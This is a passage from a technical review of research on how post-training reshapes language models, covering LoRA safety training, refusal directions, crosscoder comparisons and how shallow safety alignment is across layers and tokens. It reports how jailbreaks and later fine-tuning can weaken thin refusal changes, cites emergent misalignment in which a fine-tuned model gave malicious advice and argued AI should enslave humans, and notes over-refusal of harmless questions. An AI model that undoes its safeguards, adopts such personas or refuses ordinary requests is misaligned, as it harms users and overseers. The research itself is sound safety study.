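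A measure that ignores the size of the update supports the claim about supervised fine-tuning. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured the share of OLMo 2's fine-tuning updates that lay in the main directions of the pretrained weights. This share was 8.63 times what would be expected by chance for matrices that read a layer's input, and 4.22 times for matrices that write its output.

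Ruscio and Thompson also ran a rare controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint of a 410-million-parameter model, they continued pretraining in one branch and applied supervised fine-tuning or DPO in two others, with the same optimizer, batch size and number of steps. This time they compared the updates with the leading principal components of the activations. In the matrices that read a layer's input, the share of the update along those components was 3.5 to 6.9 times the random share in all three branches. Ordinary late pretraining showed the same pattern. They conclude that the pattern comes from the stage of training rather than the objective. If so, lateness itself affects an update's direction, though this finding does not concern its size.

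### Safety training with and without LoRA

Safety training can change a model's weights along many more dimensions than the new behavior needs. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful requests paired with refusals. When they trained all the weights, the updates had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, far below the maximum, which is in the thousands for most of these matrices. LoRA of rank 1 made the model about as safe and preserved much more of its reasoning ability.

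They suspect that the extra directions are what damages reasoning. In their simplified linear model, where the old and new tasks use perpendicular inputs, the damage from LoRA grows as:

damage to the old ability ∝ (surplus rank) ÷ (stable rank of the old ability)

If a LoRA update has one more rank than the new task needs, the damage to an old ability is about 1% of the maximum when that ability has a stable rank of 100, and about 10% when it has a stable rank of 10. Reasoning presumably uses many directions, which would explain why it survives. When the researchers gave safety training to a small model that had no special reasoning training, LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off. This fits the theory, although they didn't measure the stable rank of either ability.

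LoRA updates can also be larger than those from full fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found this in most layers of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the 8-billion model, LoRA training on refusals cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from 18.3% to 0.45%, while the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the score dropped to 9.3, at least partly because the model began refusing harmless questions.

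Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the updates. They compared the strongest input directions of each update with those of the original weights, using a similarity score from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In the matrices with the most overlap, the highest score was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Scores as low as LoRA's are close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical similarity of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and the highest of thousands of such scores would be several times that. The overlap under full fine-tuning is therefore the unusual result, and LoRA may preserve abilities mainly by avoiding it.

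Researchers disagree about whether LoRA is generally good enough for safety training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, report that standard LoRA lags behind full fine-tuning. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman in support, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments point the other way for reasoning models. When Wang and colleagues started LoRA from directions that a sparse autoencoder had linked to safety, they raised a 9-billion-parameter model's safety rate to 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points above full fine-tuning, while training 0.19% of the parameters. Other researchers have found that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights, which also suggests that a small update can be enough.

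### Why small updates can have large effects

A small update can have a large effect if its changes add up instead of canceling. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the weights have random signs and a size of about 0.02. The output will typically have a size of about 0.02 × √4096 = 1.28. If every weight changes by 0.1%, or 0.00002, and the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and shift the output by about 0.0013. But if each change has the same sign as its input, they shift the output by 4,096 × 0.00002 = 0.082, which is 64 times as much and over 6% of the output's typical size. Such shifts can build up across a model's many layers, and a small shift in probability is enough to change the next token when two candidates are almost equally likely.

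A rank-1 update can work in the same way. It reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction in the output. If harmful requests already differ from harmless ones along the direction it reads, the update can push the model toward refusing only the harmful ones.

Shiromani measured how much the direction of real updates matters. The measure, leverage, compares an update with random changes of the same size to the same model:

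leverage = (KL divergence from a small move along the update) ÷ (KL divergence from an equally small random move)

Leverage was about 1 for long stretches of pretraining, 5 for supervised fine-tuning, 400 to 1,500 for reinforcement learning and 400 to 23,000 for DPO. The DPO update of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a relative norm of 0.00085 and a leverage of 1,452. Because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance for small weight changes, a random change would have to be √1452, or about 38, times as large as this update to alter the model's predictions as much. Its norm would then be about 3% of the weights' norm.

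These numbers also seem to conflict with part of Zhu and colleagues' theory, in which reinforcement learning is confined to directions that hardly affect the output. The updates from reinforcement learning may avoid the main directions of the weights, but they affect the output hundreds of times more than random changes do.

The differences between stages partly reflect how far each one moved the weights. In Shiromani's controlled runs, leverage usually fell as supervised fine-tuning or DPO continued. When both methods had moved the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter model equally far, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning.

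### Update size and fragility

The size of an update doesn't determine how easily further training can undo it, because the direction of the later update also matters. Suppose safety training produces an update with a relative norm of 0.001. A later update of the same size in exactly the opposite direction would cancel it, while one a hundred times larger could leave the refusals intact if it didn't affect how the model responds to harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken the directions that safety depends on.

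Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained many versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and then tested its older abilities. Here too, the size of the weight change didn't consistently match how much the model forgot, and neither did its sparsity or rank. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicted forgetting much better, accounting for 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image network. These experiments measured the effect on older abilities, so they don't show how long the newly trained behavior would last.

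Small updates can survive some kinds of damage better than large ones. Shiromani randomly deleted 90% of the individual changes in an update and multiplied the rest by ten to compensate. For the small OLMo 2 model's reinforcement learning update, this shifted predictions only 2% as much as the update itself had, measured by KL divergence. The same deletion largely broke the far larger updates typical of supervised fine-tuning. But random deletion does much less damage than training, because its errors tend to cancel, while fine-tuning can change many weights at once in ways that weaken a behavior.

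## Does post-training build new features or redirect existing ones?

Post-training seems mostly to redirect features that pretraining built. It probably builds some new ones too, but the tools for comparing models can't always distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model uses in a new way.

If post-training builds new features for refusal, then nothing in the base model separates the requests it should refuse from the ones it should answer, and fine-tuning has to create that distinction. If post-training redirects existing features, the base model already computes whether a request is harmful, because this helps it predict text, and fine-tuning makes a small change that connects that feature to the words of a refusal. The harmfulness feature could then be as strong as any other feature from pretraining, even if its connection to refusal is weak.

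### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the redirection account in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using transformers small enough to analyze in detail. They pretrained the models to count letters in a string, among other tasks, and then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. To create a shortcut, they gave some or all of the fine-tuning strings exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a's could get those strings right by counting a's and adding one.

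Whether a model took the shortcut depended on its pretraining. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining were about b, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When b was common in pretraining and at least some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern, the model learned to count b's properly.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. To find it, they took the models that had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning and deleted the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the ability to count b's. Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the layers of most fine-tuned models about as well as before fine-tuning.

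After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b's, the researchers trained the models to count a's again, and the skill returned quickly. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered it within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model originally trained on b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's.

Jain and colleagues found similar behavior in language models trained on simple children's stories. They taught the models to write plot twists in pretraining, then fine-tuned them to stop. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model with no twists in its pretraining data. After 30 steps of training on twists, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

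These experiments show that fine-tuning can produce a wrapper, but not that it always does. The shortcut made it unusually easy for a thin change to succeed. The learning rate also mattered, but only in models that had rarely counted b's. In those models, the old count was harder to read after fine-tuning at a tenth of the pretraining rate than at a hundredth. Among the post-training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, only preference training and reinforcement learning used rates that low, so the wrapper description may fit those two stages better than it fits supervised fine-tuning.

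### Why training reuses strong features

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical reason for reuse. They studied a simple linear network in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Many different solutions can fit the fine-tuning data, and training settles on the one with the lowest total cost. For a small coefficient z on a feature, their cost formula reduces to:

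cost ≈ z² ÷ (2√k)

Here k is larger for features that the network relied on in pretraining. In the simplest case, where both layers start pretraining at the same scale c and the output weights restart from zero before fine-tuning, a feature with pretraining coefficient β has:

√k = 2c × (1 + √(1 + β²/c²))

If c is 0.1, √k is 0.4 for a feature that pretraining ignored (β = 0) and about 2.2 for one that it used (β = 1). The old feature is about 5.5 times easier to use, so fine-tuning will use it over the ignored one whenever it helps. How much the network also refines its old features depends on the scale of the initial weights. With smaller initial weights in the earlier layer, it can reuse features and keep improving them.

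Fine-tuning can reuse features only if pretraining has built suitable ones. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random starting weights and data order, and they finished with nearly the same loss. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to judge angles between lines connecting cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On test examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across models.

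The models that generalized best tended to change their weights least. Most of the others also learned the training task, but by reshaping their representations of the cities. When Yang and Park penalized such changes, models with poor representations could no longer learn the task well.

In another experiment, the pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on statements that linked the two groups blurred the maps without properly merging them, and none of 25 runs generalized. The maps did join when a model was trained to copy the activations of another model trained on mixed data. Fine-tuning can therefore change representations substantially, but in these models it was bad at building well-organized new ones. The models had only six layers, and Yang and Park did not repeat the map-joining experiment in language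 models.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

In a full-sized language model, researchers don't know in advance which features to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one recognizable concept. A crosscoder builds a single dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has one strength on a given input, but a separate direction in each model:

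base activations ≈ sum of (strength × base direction) over all features

chat activations ≈ sum of (strength × chat direction) over all features

A feature that helps describe both models gets a direction of substantial length for each. If a feature's direction for the base model shrinks to almost zero length, researchers count that feature as exclusive to the chat model.

Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, introduced the method and applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Of 1 million features, four to five thousand (about 0.5%) were exclusive to each model. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand had directions that were nearly unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspect that these are old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way.

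Even such small counts can be too high. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces the overcounting to the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. The original method penalizes the length of each direction, so a feature that is present but weak in the base model can lose its base direction. It also penalizes one shared feature as much as two exclusive features that could replace it, so training doesn't favor the shared one.

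Minder and colleagues instead limited how many features can be active at a time, which makes one shared feature cheaper than two exclusive ones. They also tested each supposedly new feature by checking how well it explained the earlier model's activations, and counted it as false if it explained them more than 60% as strongly as the later model's. Each row below gives the number of features that appeared exclusive to the later model:

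| Models compared | Original method | Share of these that were false | Revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 |

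The Gemma dictionary had 73,728 features, so the exclusive share fell from 4.3% to 0.2%. The 0.2% figure is probably too low because the revised method favors shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. The count also depends on the cutoff. In the revised Gemma dictionary, 301 features explained the base model less than 20% as well as they explained the chat model, and 2,035 explained it less than 60% as well. By the looser standard, 2.8% of the dictionary is at least partly specific to chat.

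Competition for space in the dictionary causes a further distortion. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often in unrelated contexts. In a simulation with known features, this happened when the dictionary had room for about as many features as there were, or fewer, but not when it had room for far more. The likely reason is that when space is short, shared features take most of it because they help describe both models, leaving each exclusive feature in the dictionary to represent several in the model.

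A small set of features can still account for much of the difference between two models. Minder and colleagues added the top half of the 3,176 most chat-specific features in the revised Gemma dictionary to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of replies, this closed 50% of the gap in predictions, measured by KL divergence, while the bottom half closed 6%. Across whole replies, even the full dictionary closed only 59%, so the crosscoder did not capture much of what chat training had changed.

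A crosscoder may list an old feature as exclusive to the chat model if chat training has redirected it to respond to different inputs, so an exclusive feature isn't necessarily new. Minder and colleagues found signs of this in the original dictionary, where 109 chat-only features pointed in almost the same direction as a base-only feature, and the two features in most of these pairs were active in different contexts.

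### Stable activations, changing features

The measured change also depends on whether researchers compare activations or sparse-autoencoder features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on logical inference, mathematics, refusals and tool use. Chopra then compared each copy with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity between activations never fell below 0.96, but the similarity between features fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer of the copy trained on inference. In the copy trained on refusals, the lowest similarities were 0.980 for activations and 0.707 for features.

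Both results can be true at once. Suppose an activation consists of a large component of size 10 that barely depends on the input and a feature of size 1 orthogonal to it. If training replaces that feature with another of the same size, orthogonal to both, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the similarity between the old and new features is 0. High similarity between activations is therefore weak evidence that little has changed.

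The drop in feature similarity isn't good evidence of new features either. The autoencoder sets a feature to zero whenever it falls below a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off. Chopra also kept the dictionary of old features fixed, so it has no entry for a new one. A new feature would show up only as a change in the mix of old features, which is also consistent with redirection, or as activity the dictionary fails to capture.

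Chopra started with an instruction-tuned model, and so measured what a little extra fine-tuning does to a finished chat model. Turning a base model into a chat model could have quite a different effect. Some of the changes had no obvious connection to the task. After training on inference, four of the ten most disrupted features in a late layer were related to computer code, though ten features is a small sample.

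### How much fine-tuning contributes to a response

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure the effect of fine-tuning on a single prompt. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. At every layer, they feed the fine-tuned model's current state into the corresponding pretrained layer and record what that layer would have added. The difference between this and what the fine-tuned layer actually adds is the contribution of fine-tuning. With P as the sum of the pretrained outputs over all layers, F as the sum of the differences, and both taken at the last token of the prompt:

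TuCo = ‖F‖ ÷ (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

For this measure, ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values. If P has size 9 and F has size 1, TuCo is 0.1.

The contribution depends on the input. In seven of nine models, a random chat prompt had a higher TuCo than a random piece of web text at least 93% of the time. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, harmful requests in English had the highest TuCo, followed by Japanese, Hungarian, and then Swahili and Malayalam. This order roughly matches the amount of web text in each language. Three kinds of jailbreak lowered TuCo, and TuCo was usually lower when a jailbreak worked than when it failed.

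This fits the idea of a thin change that some inputs activate more than others and that a jailbreak can partly bypass. Nuti and colleagues also scaled F directly. Making it 25% larger increased the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, so the size of F affects behavior. But TuCo measures only the contribution's size, so amplifying an old feature and adding a new one of the same size would give the same value.

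### Refusal

Refusal is the best-studied case of a behavior learned late in training that seems to use a feature learned earlier. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusals in a range of open chat models depend heavily on one direction in the activations. This direction is roughly the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

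The same direction was already present before safety training. When the researchers gave harmful and harmless requests to chat models and their base models, the activations lined up with the direction to a similar degree in both. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposes an existing feature. Base models do not refuse by default, and the comparison shows only that they distinguish the two kinds of request along this direction, not that they connect it to refusing.

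However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which base models refused some harmful instructions, and in which a refusal direction taken from the chat model also worked in its base model. Part of the connection between harmful instructions and refusal may therefore exist before post-training. Ordinary web text might be enough to teach it, but developers such as the Olmo team also add instructions and answers late in pretraining, so a base model may already have seen examples of an assistant responding to users.

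Later research has found that refusal takes up more than one dimension:

- *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for directions that control refusal by optimizing them directly instead of averaging activations. In every model tested, refusal spanned a cone, meaning a set of directions that also contains their positive mixtures, with up to five dimensions.
- *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Each had its own direction, built from a core of shared features and others specific to the category.
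- *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusing because a request is unsafe with declining because the model doesn't know the answer. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those for matched control prompts.

Minder and colleagues also found several refusal features in Gemma's chat model. When they strengthened one tied to harmful instructions and asked how to make cheese, the model objected that cheesemaking was complex and needed safety precautions. When they strengthened one tied to stereotypes and asked the same question, it warned against generalizing about groups of people. Both times, it then discussed how to make cheese.

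A single direction can still work well even if there are many. Suppose each of 11 categories of harmful request shifts the activations by 1 unit along a shared core direction and 1 unit along a direction of its own, with all 12 directions at right angles to each other. Each category's shift then lies 45 degrees from the core. Averaging the 11 shifts keeps the core part at full length but shrinks the separate parts to a combined length of √11/11, or about 0.3, so the average lies only about 17 degrees from the core. Averaging over many kinds of harmful request will therefore tend to preserve the shift they share and obscure the differences between them.

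### Emergent misalignment

Redirection can also produce behavior that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice in unrelated conversations and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. They named this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear in models trained on the same code when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

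Examples of flawed code contain nothing about enslaving humans, so the model must have learned about such views elsewhere. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after this kind of training. Several features associated with misaligned personas became more active. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned model. The simplest explanation is that pretraining had taught the model to imitate many kinds of characters, and the narrow training made one of them more prominent.

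Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored the model's earlier behavior. One would expect this quick reversal if the narrow training had changed how readily the model adopts a persona, without building the persona itself. But the reversal doesn't prove this, since the harmless examples also pushed the model back toward behavior that its original post-training had already taught it.

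Other comparison tools can miss such changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several crosscoders on ten models with deliberately trained quirks, including emergent misalignment. A crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for differences between the models being compared found relevant features in all ten cases, while a rival design found them in six. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a similar advantage for reserved space when comparing unrelated models. A standard crosscoder may therefore find nothing because the change is too small to be included in its dictionary. Reserving space makes differences easier to find but doesn't show whether they are new features or existing ones used differently.

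### A thin change on top of strong features

If post-training mostly redirects existing features, the strength of a late behavior depends at least on the feature it uses and on the connection from that feature to the behavior. Suppose an activation is +3 for harmful requests and −3 for harmless ones, and safety training adds a connection of weight 0.2 from it to refusal. A harmful request then pushes the model toward refusal by 0.6. If later training cuts the weight to 0.05, the push falls to 0.15 and the model may stop refusing. The activation is still +3 or −3, so harmfulness explains as much variance as before and a probe can detect it just as well.

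Measuring how strongly a model represents harmfulness may therefore reveal more about pretraining than about safety training. A model with a strong representation of harmfulness can still have refusals that are easy to remove, and it can still recognize harmful requests after they are removed. A model that refuses may also be able to produce the answer it withholds, just as the letter-counting models kept the ability to count a's.

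A small connection between an existing feature and a new behavior is quick to learn because the model needs to change so little, and it can be quick to undo for the same reason. It may still last if later training doesn't affect it. If pretraining hasn't built a suitable feature, post-training has to learn new features from less data, and both those features and their connection to the behavior may be weak.

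## How far does post-training reach through the layers and through a response?

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's activations most in the layers near the output, and ordinary safety training changes its predictions most in the first few tokens of a response. Researchers call both patterns "shallow", but they are separate. A model runs every token through all its layers, so a change confined to the last layer could alter every word of a reply, and a change spread over all the layers could matter only for the first word. Qi and colleagues made the token pattern widely known in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), where they also noted that safety may have other kinds of depth.

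### Change grows toward the output

The broadest evidence on layers comes from *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. Billa (2026) fine-tuned 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and recorded their activations on the same 290 inputs before and after fine-tuning. At each of seven depths, Billa rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference, which is 0 if the two sets are identical apart from a rotation and about 1.41 if they are unrelated. A straight line fitted through the seven values has a positive slope if the change grows toward the output.

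The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs on the smaller models, and the one exception was nearly flat. It was also positive in all 12 ordinary runs on models with 1.3 billion parameters or more, although Billa used only LoRA above 1.4 billion. How sharply the change was concentrated depended mostly on the model's architecture. The last of the seven depths accounted for 37% of the total change in one model and practically all of it in another.

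*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the weights of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Fine-tuning hardly changed the early layers, and the changes grew steadily after the midpoint.

### Taking away the larger gradients

Training computes its corrections, or gradients, backward from the output, and the layers closest to the output tend to receive the largest ones. This alone may explain why the late layers change most.

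To test this, Billa repeated some runs with an equal-step control. After each training step, the control rescales every layer's update to a relative norm of 0.001 without changing its direction. If an early layer's update has a relative norm of 0.0002 and a late layer's has 0.002, the control multiplies the first by five and halves the second. If larger updates fully explained the slope, it should disappear under this control.

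Training on next-token prediction gave mixed results. The ordinary slopes for the last two models in the table are ranges over several model sizes in the same family.

| Model | Slope in ordinary training | Slope with equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2, 345 million | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.131 | 0.000 |
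| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0.179–0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.131–0.174 | 0.265 |

Among the small models, the slope held up best in those whose layers run their two main components one after the other, as OPT and GPT-2 do. It weakened or disappeared in CodeGen and Pythia, which run the two in parallel. Models with more than a billion parameters did not show this difference.

Across five small models and four training objectives, the slope stayed positive in 13 of 20 cases, though in one case only barely. Six of the seven exceptions involved objectives that compare whole sentences instead of predicting tokens. With those objectives, the early layers of these models receive almost no gradient, so the control may have amplified noise there. Larger gradients near the output therefore explain part of the pattern, but how much they explain depends on the model and the objective.

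The part that survives doesn't necessarily mean that late layers have a special role in fine-tuning. Each layer takes the output of the layers before it, so its activations also reflect every earlier change. If each of 16 layers added an unrelated change of size 1, the total change would be about 2 after four layers and 4 after sixteen, even though every layer changed by the same amount. Activations usually grow through the layers as well, which would offset some of this. The equal-step control removes differences in update size, but not this accumulation.

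Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changes the output layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while supervised fine-tuning changes the layers more evenly. The evidence is thin, because the maximum change in the output layer was only slightly larger after reinforcement learning than in one of the supervised versions.

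### Does safety training change earlier layers?

Chopra's experiments on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 suggest that safety training might be an exception. Chopra identified the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations, pushed the original model's activations along each one, and counted the sparse-autoencoder features that switched on or off:

| Training task | Features switched at layer 7 of 26 | Features switched at layer 22 |
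|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 30 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 20 |
| Logical inference | 10 | 10 |
| Tool use | 10 | 50 |

Refusal training was the only task with a higher count in the early layer, at 30 features versus 10 in the later layer. These counts are much coarser than they look, because Chopra first flagged the directions that switched unusually many features, then listed the top ten features for each. The refusal counts therefore reflect three flagged directions in the early layer and one in the later layer.

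The overall change from refusal training was still largest near the output. The similarity between the old and new features was 0.898 at layer 7, 0.883 at layer 13 and 0.707 at layer 22. So Chopra's results don't contradict Billa's. Safety training may disturb the early layers in more distinct ways than other tasks do, but a difference of two directions in one small model is weak evidence for this.

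### Putting base activations into a tuned model

Large changes in activations may not have large effects on behavior, so Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, used behavior to measure how far fine-tuning reaches through the layers. They ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same harmful requests, replaced the tuned model's activations at one chosen layer with the base model's, and let the tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation.

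Refusals became rarer as the replacement moved toward the output. The table gives the depth at which the refusal rate had fallen halfway from the tuned model's level to the base model's. Depth is measured from 0% at the input to 100% at the output.

| Tuned model | Halfway depth |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 31% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | About 31% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | About 35% |
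| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | About 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | About 75% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion, after supervised fine-tuning only | About 88% |

The figure for Llama 2 is less certain because many of its responses became incoherent when the replacement came beyond about 30%, while the other models mostly kept writing coherent text. Sharma and Trivedi use the term "representational inertia" to mean that the tuned layers can still process the base model's activations and respond to them much as the base model would.

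A high percentage for the halfway depth means that the last tuned layers can preserve much of fine-tuning's effect by themselves. At Tülu 3's halfway point, the last eighth of the tuned layers was enough to preserve half of the effect on refusals, while Mistral needed more than two thirds of its layers. Across 29 combinations of model and behavior, the halfway depth had no clear relation to which layers' weights had changed most.

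### Why this doesn't locate refusal

Sharma and Trivedi warn against concluding that refusal is located in the first third of Mistral and near the end of Tülu 3. If base activations remove a behavior at some point in the model, fine-tuning either made the relevant changes before that point or also made changes after it that can't overcome the base model's activations.

If replacing a tuned model's early layers with the base model's removes a behavior, that behavior may still depend on changes to the late layers too. Suppose a model refuses when the product of two numbers exceeds 3. The early layers set the first number, the strength of a harm signal, and the late layers set the second, the weight they give to that signal. Both numbers are 1 in the base model and 2 in the tuned model, so the products are 1 and 4, and only the tuned model refuses. Replacing the tuned early layers with the base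 model's gives 1 × 2 = 2, and refusal disappears. But combining the tuned early layers with the base model's late layers gives 2 × 1 = 2, which is also too low, so refusal depends on both halves.

To locate a behavior, researchers therefore also have to check whether the tuned model's early layers can install it in the base model. When Sharma and Trivedi ran this check, some behaviors appeared and disappeared at similar depths, while others needed many more tuned layers to install than to remove.

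*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a clear example of this asymmetry. Supervised fine-tuning changed how sensitively Apertus, an open model, judged short chats, moving its score from −0.23 to −0.73. Replacing the tuned model's first 8 layers with the base model's returned the score to −0.27. But when the base model was given the tuned model's first 8 layers, its score moved only to −0.31, and it took 16 tuned layers to reach −0.70. OLMo 2 showed the same asymmetry, although fine-tuning moved its score in the opposite direction.

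### The first few tokens of a response

To measure depth in tokens, researchers compute the KL divergence between the tuned and base models at each position in a response to a harmful request. With p as the tuned model's probability for a possible next token and q as the base model's, it is:

KL = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all possible next tokens

Researchers then average this divergence over many responses. Qi and colleagues did so for Llama 2 and Gemma models and found that it was concentrated in the first few tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the response to about 0.5 later.

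For a sense of scale, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that doesn't. If training raises the probability of the refusal token from 10% to 90%, the KL divergence is about 1.8, and if it raises it from 42% to 90%, about 0.5. So the later predictions in Llama 3.1 did change, but by much less.

Safety training can work by changing mostly the opening of a response because base models continue what is already there. Qi and colleagues found that even a base model tends to keep refusing once its response begins with a refusal. But if a response to a harmful request gets past its opening without a refusal, a shallowly trained model predicts the rest much as its base model would. The model may still represent the harm at that point, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harm signals remain readable in the activations late in a response.

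### Why later tokens change less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive the pattern from the gradients of training. Their starting point is what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response in the way it began. The argument runs as follows for supervised fine-tuning:

1. The loss for each token of an example refusal is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Training pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p, so a token that the model already expects gets almost no push.
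2. A base model rarely expects a refusal to begin. But once it sees the first few words of one, it expects the rest.
3. The opening tokens therefore get strong pushes and the later ones get weak pushes.
4. After the update, the model's predictions for the later tokens are still close to the base model's and still confident. The next update therefore also falls mainly on the opening, and so on through training.

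Suppose the base model gives the first four tokens of a refusal probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. The push on each token is one minus its probability, so the pushes are 0.95, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the first token receives 59% of the total.

The argument also applies to DPO. In each pair, the base model assigns high probability to the later tokens of both the refusal and the harmful reply, so training has little to change there.

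To check the second step, Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful replies. For both kinds of response, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off at around 0.5, whereas the proof assumes values close to 1. Lyu and colleagues point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many different words would fit, and they treat the result as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

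This gap matters because a response has many more late tokens than early ones. If each of the first 5 tokens of a 100-token refusal received a push of 0.9 and each of the other 95 received 0.5, the later tokens would supply 91% of the total. Weaker pushes on individual later tokens therefore can't explain the pattern alone. The openings may still dominate because most refusals begin with nearly the same words, so their pushes add up across examples. The later text varies with the request, so its pushes may partly cancel. The proof also requires a smaller learning rate the longer training lasts, which alone limits how far any prediction can move.

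Bach and colleagues propose instead that gradients weaken along the response regardless of what the model already knows. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which they argue dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every prediction after them, so training can improve several predictions by adjusting how the model handles an early token. A late token affects little besides its own prediction.

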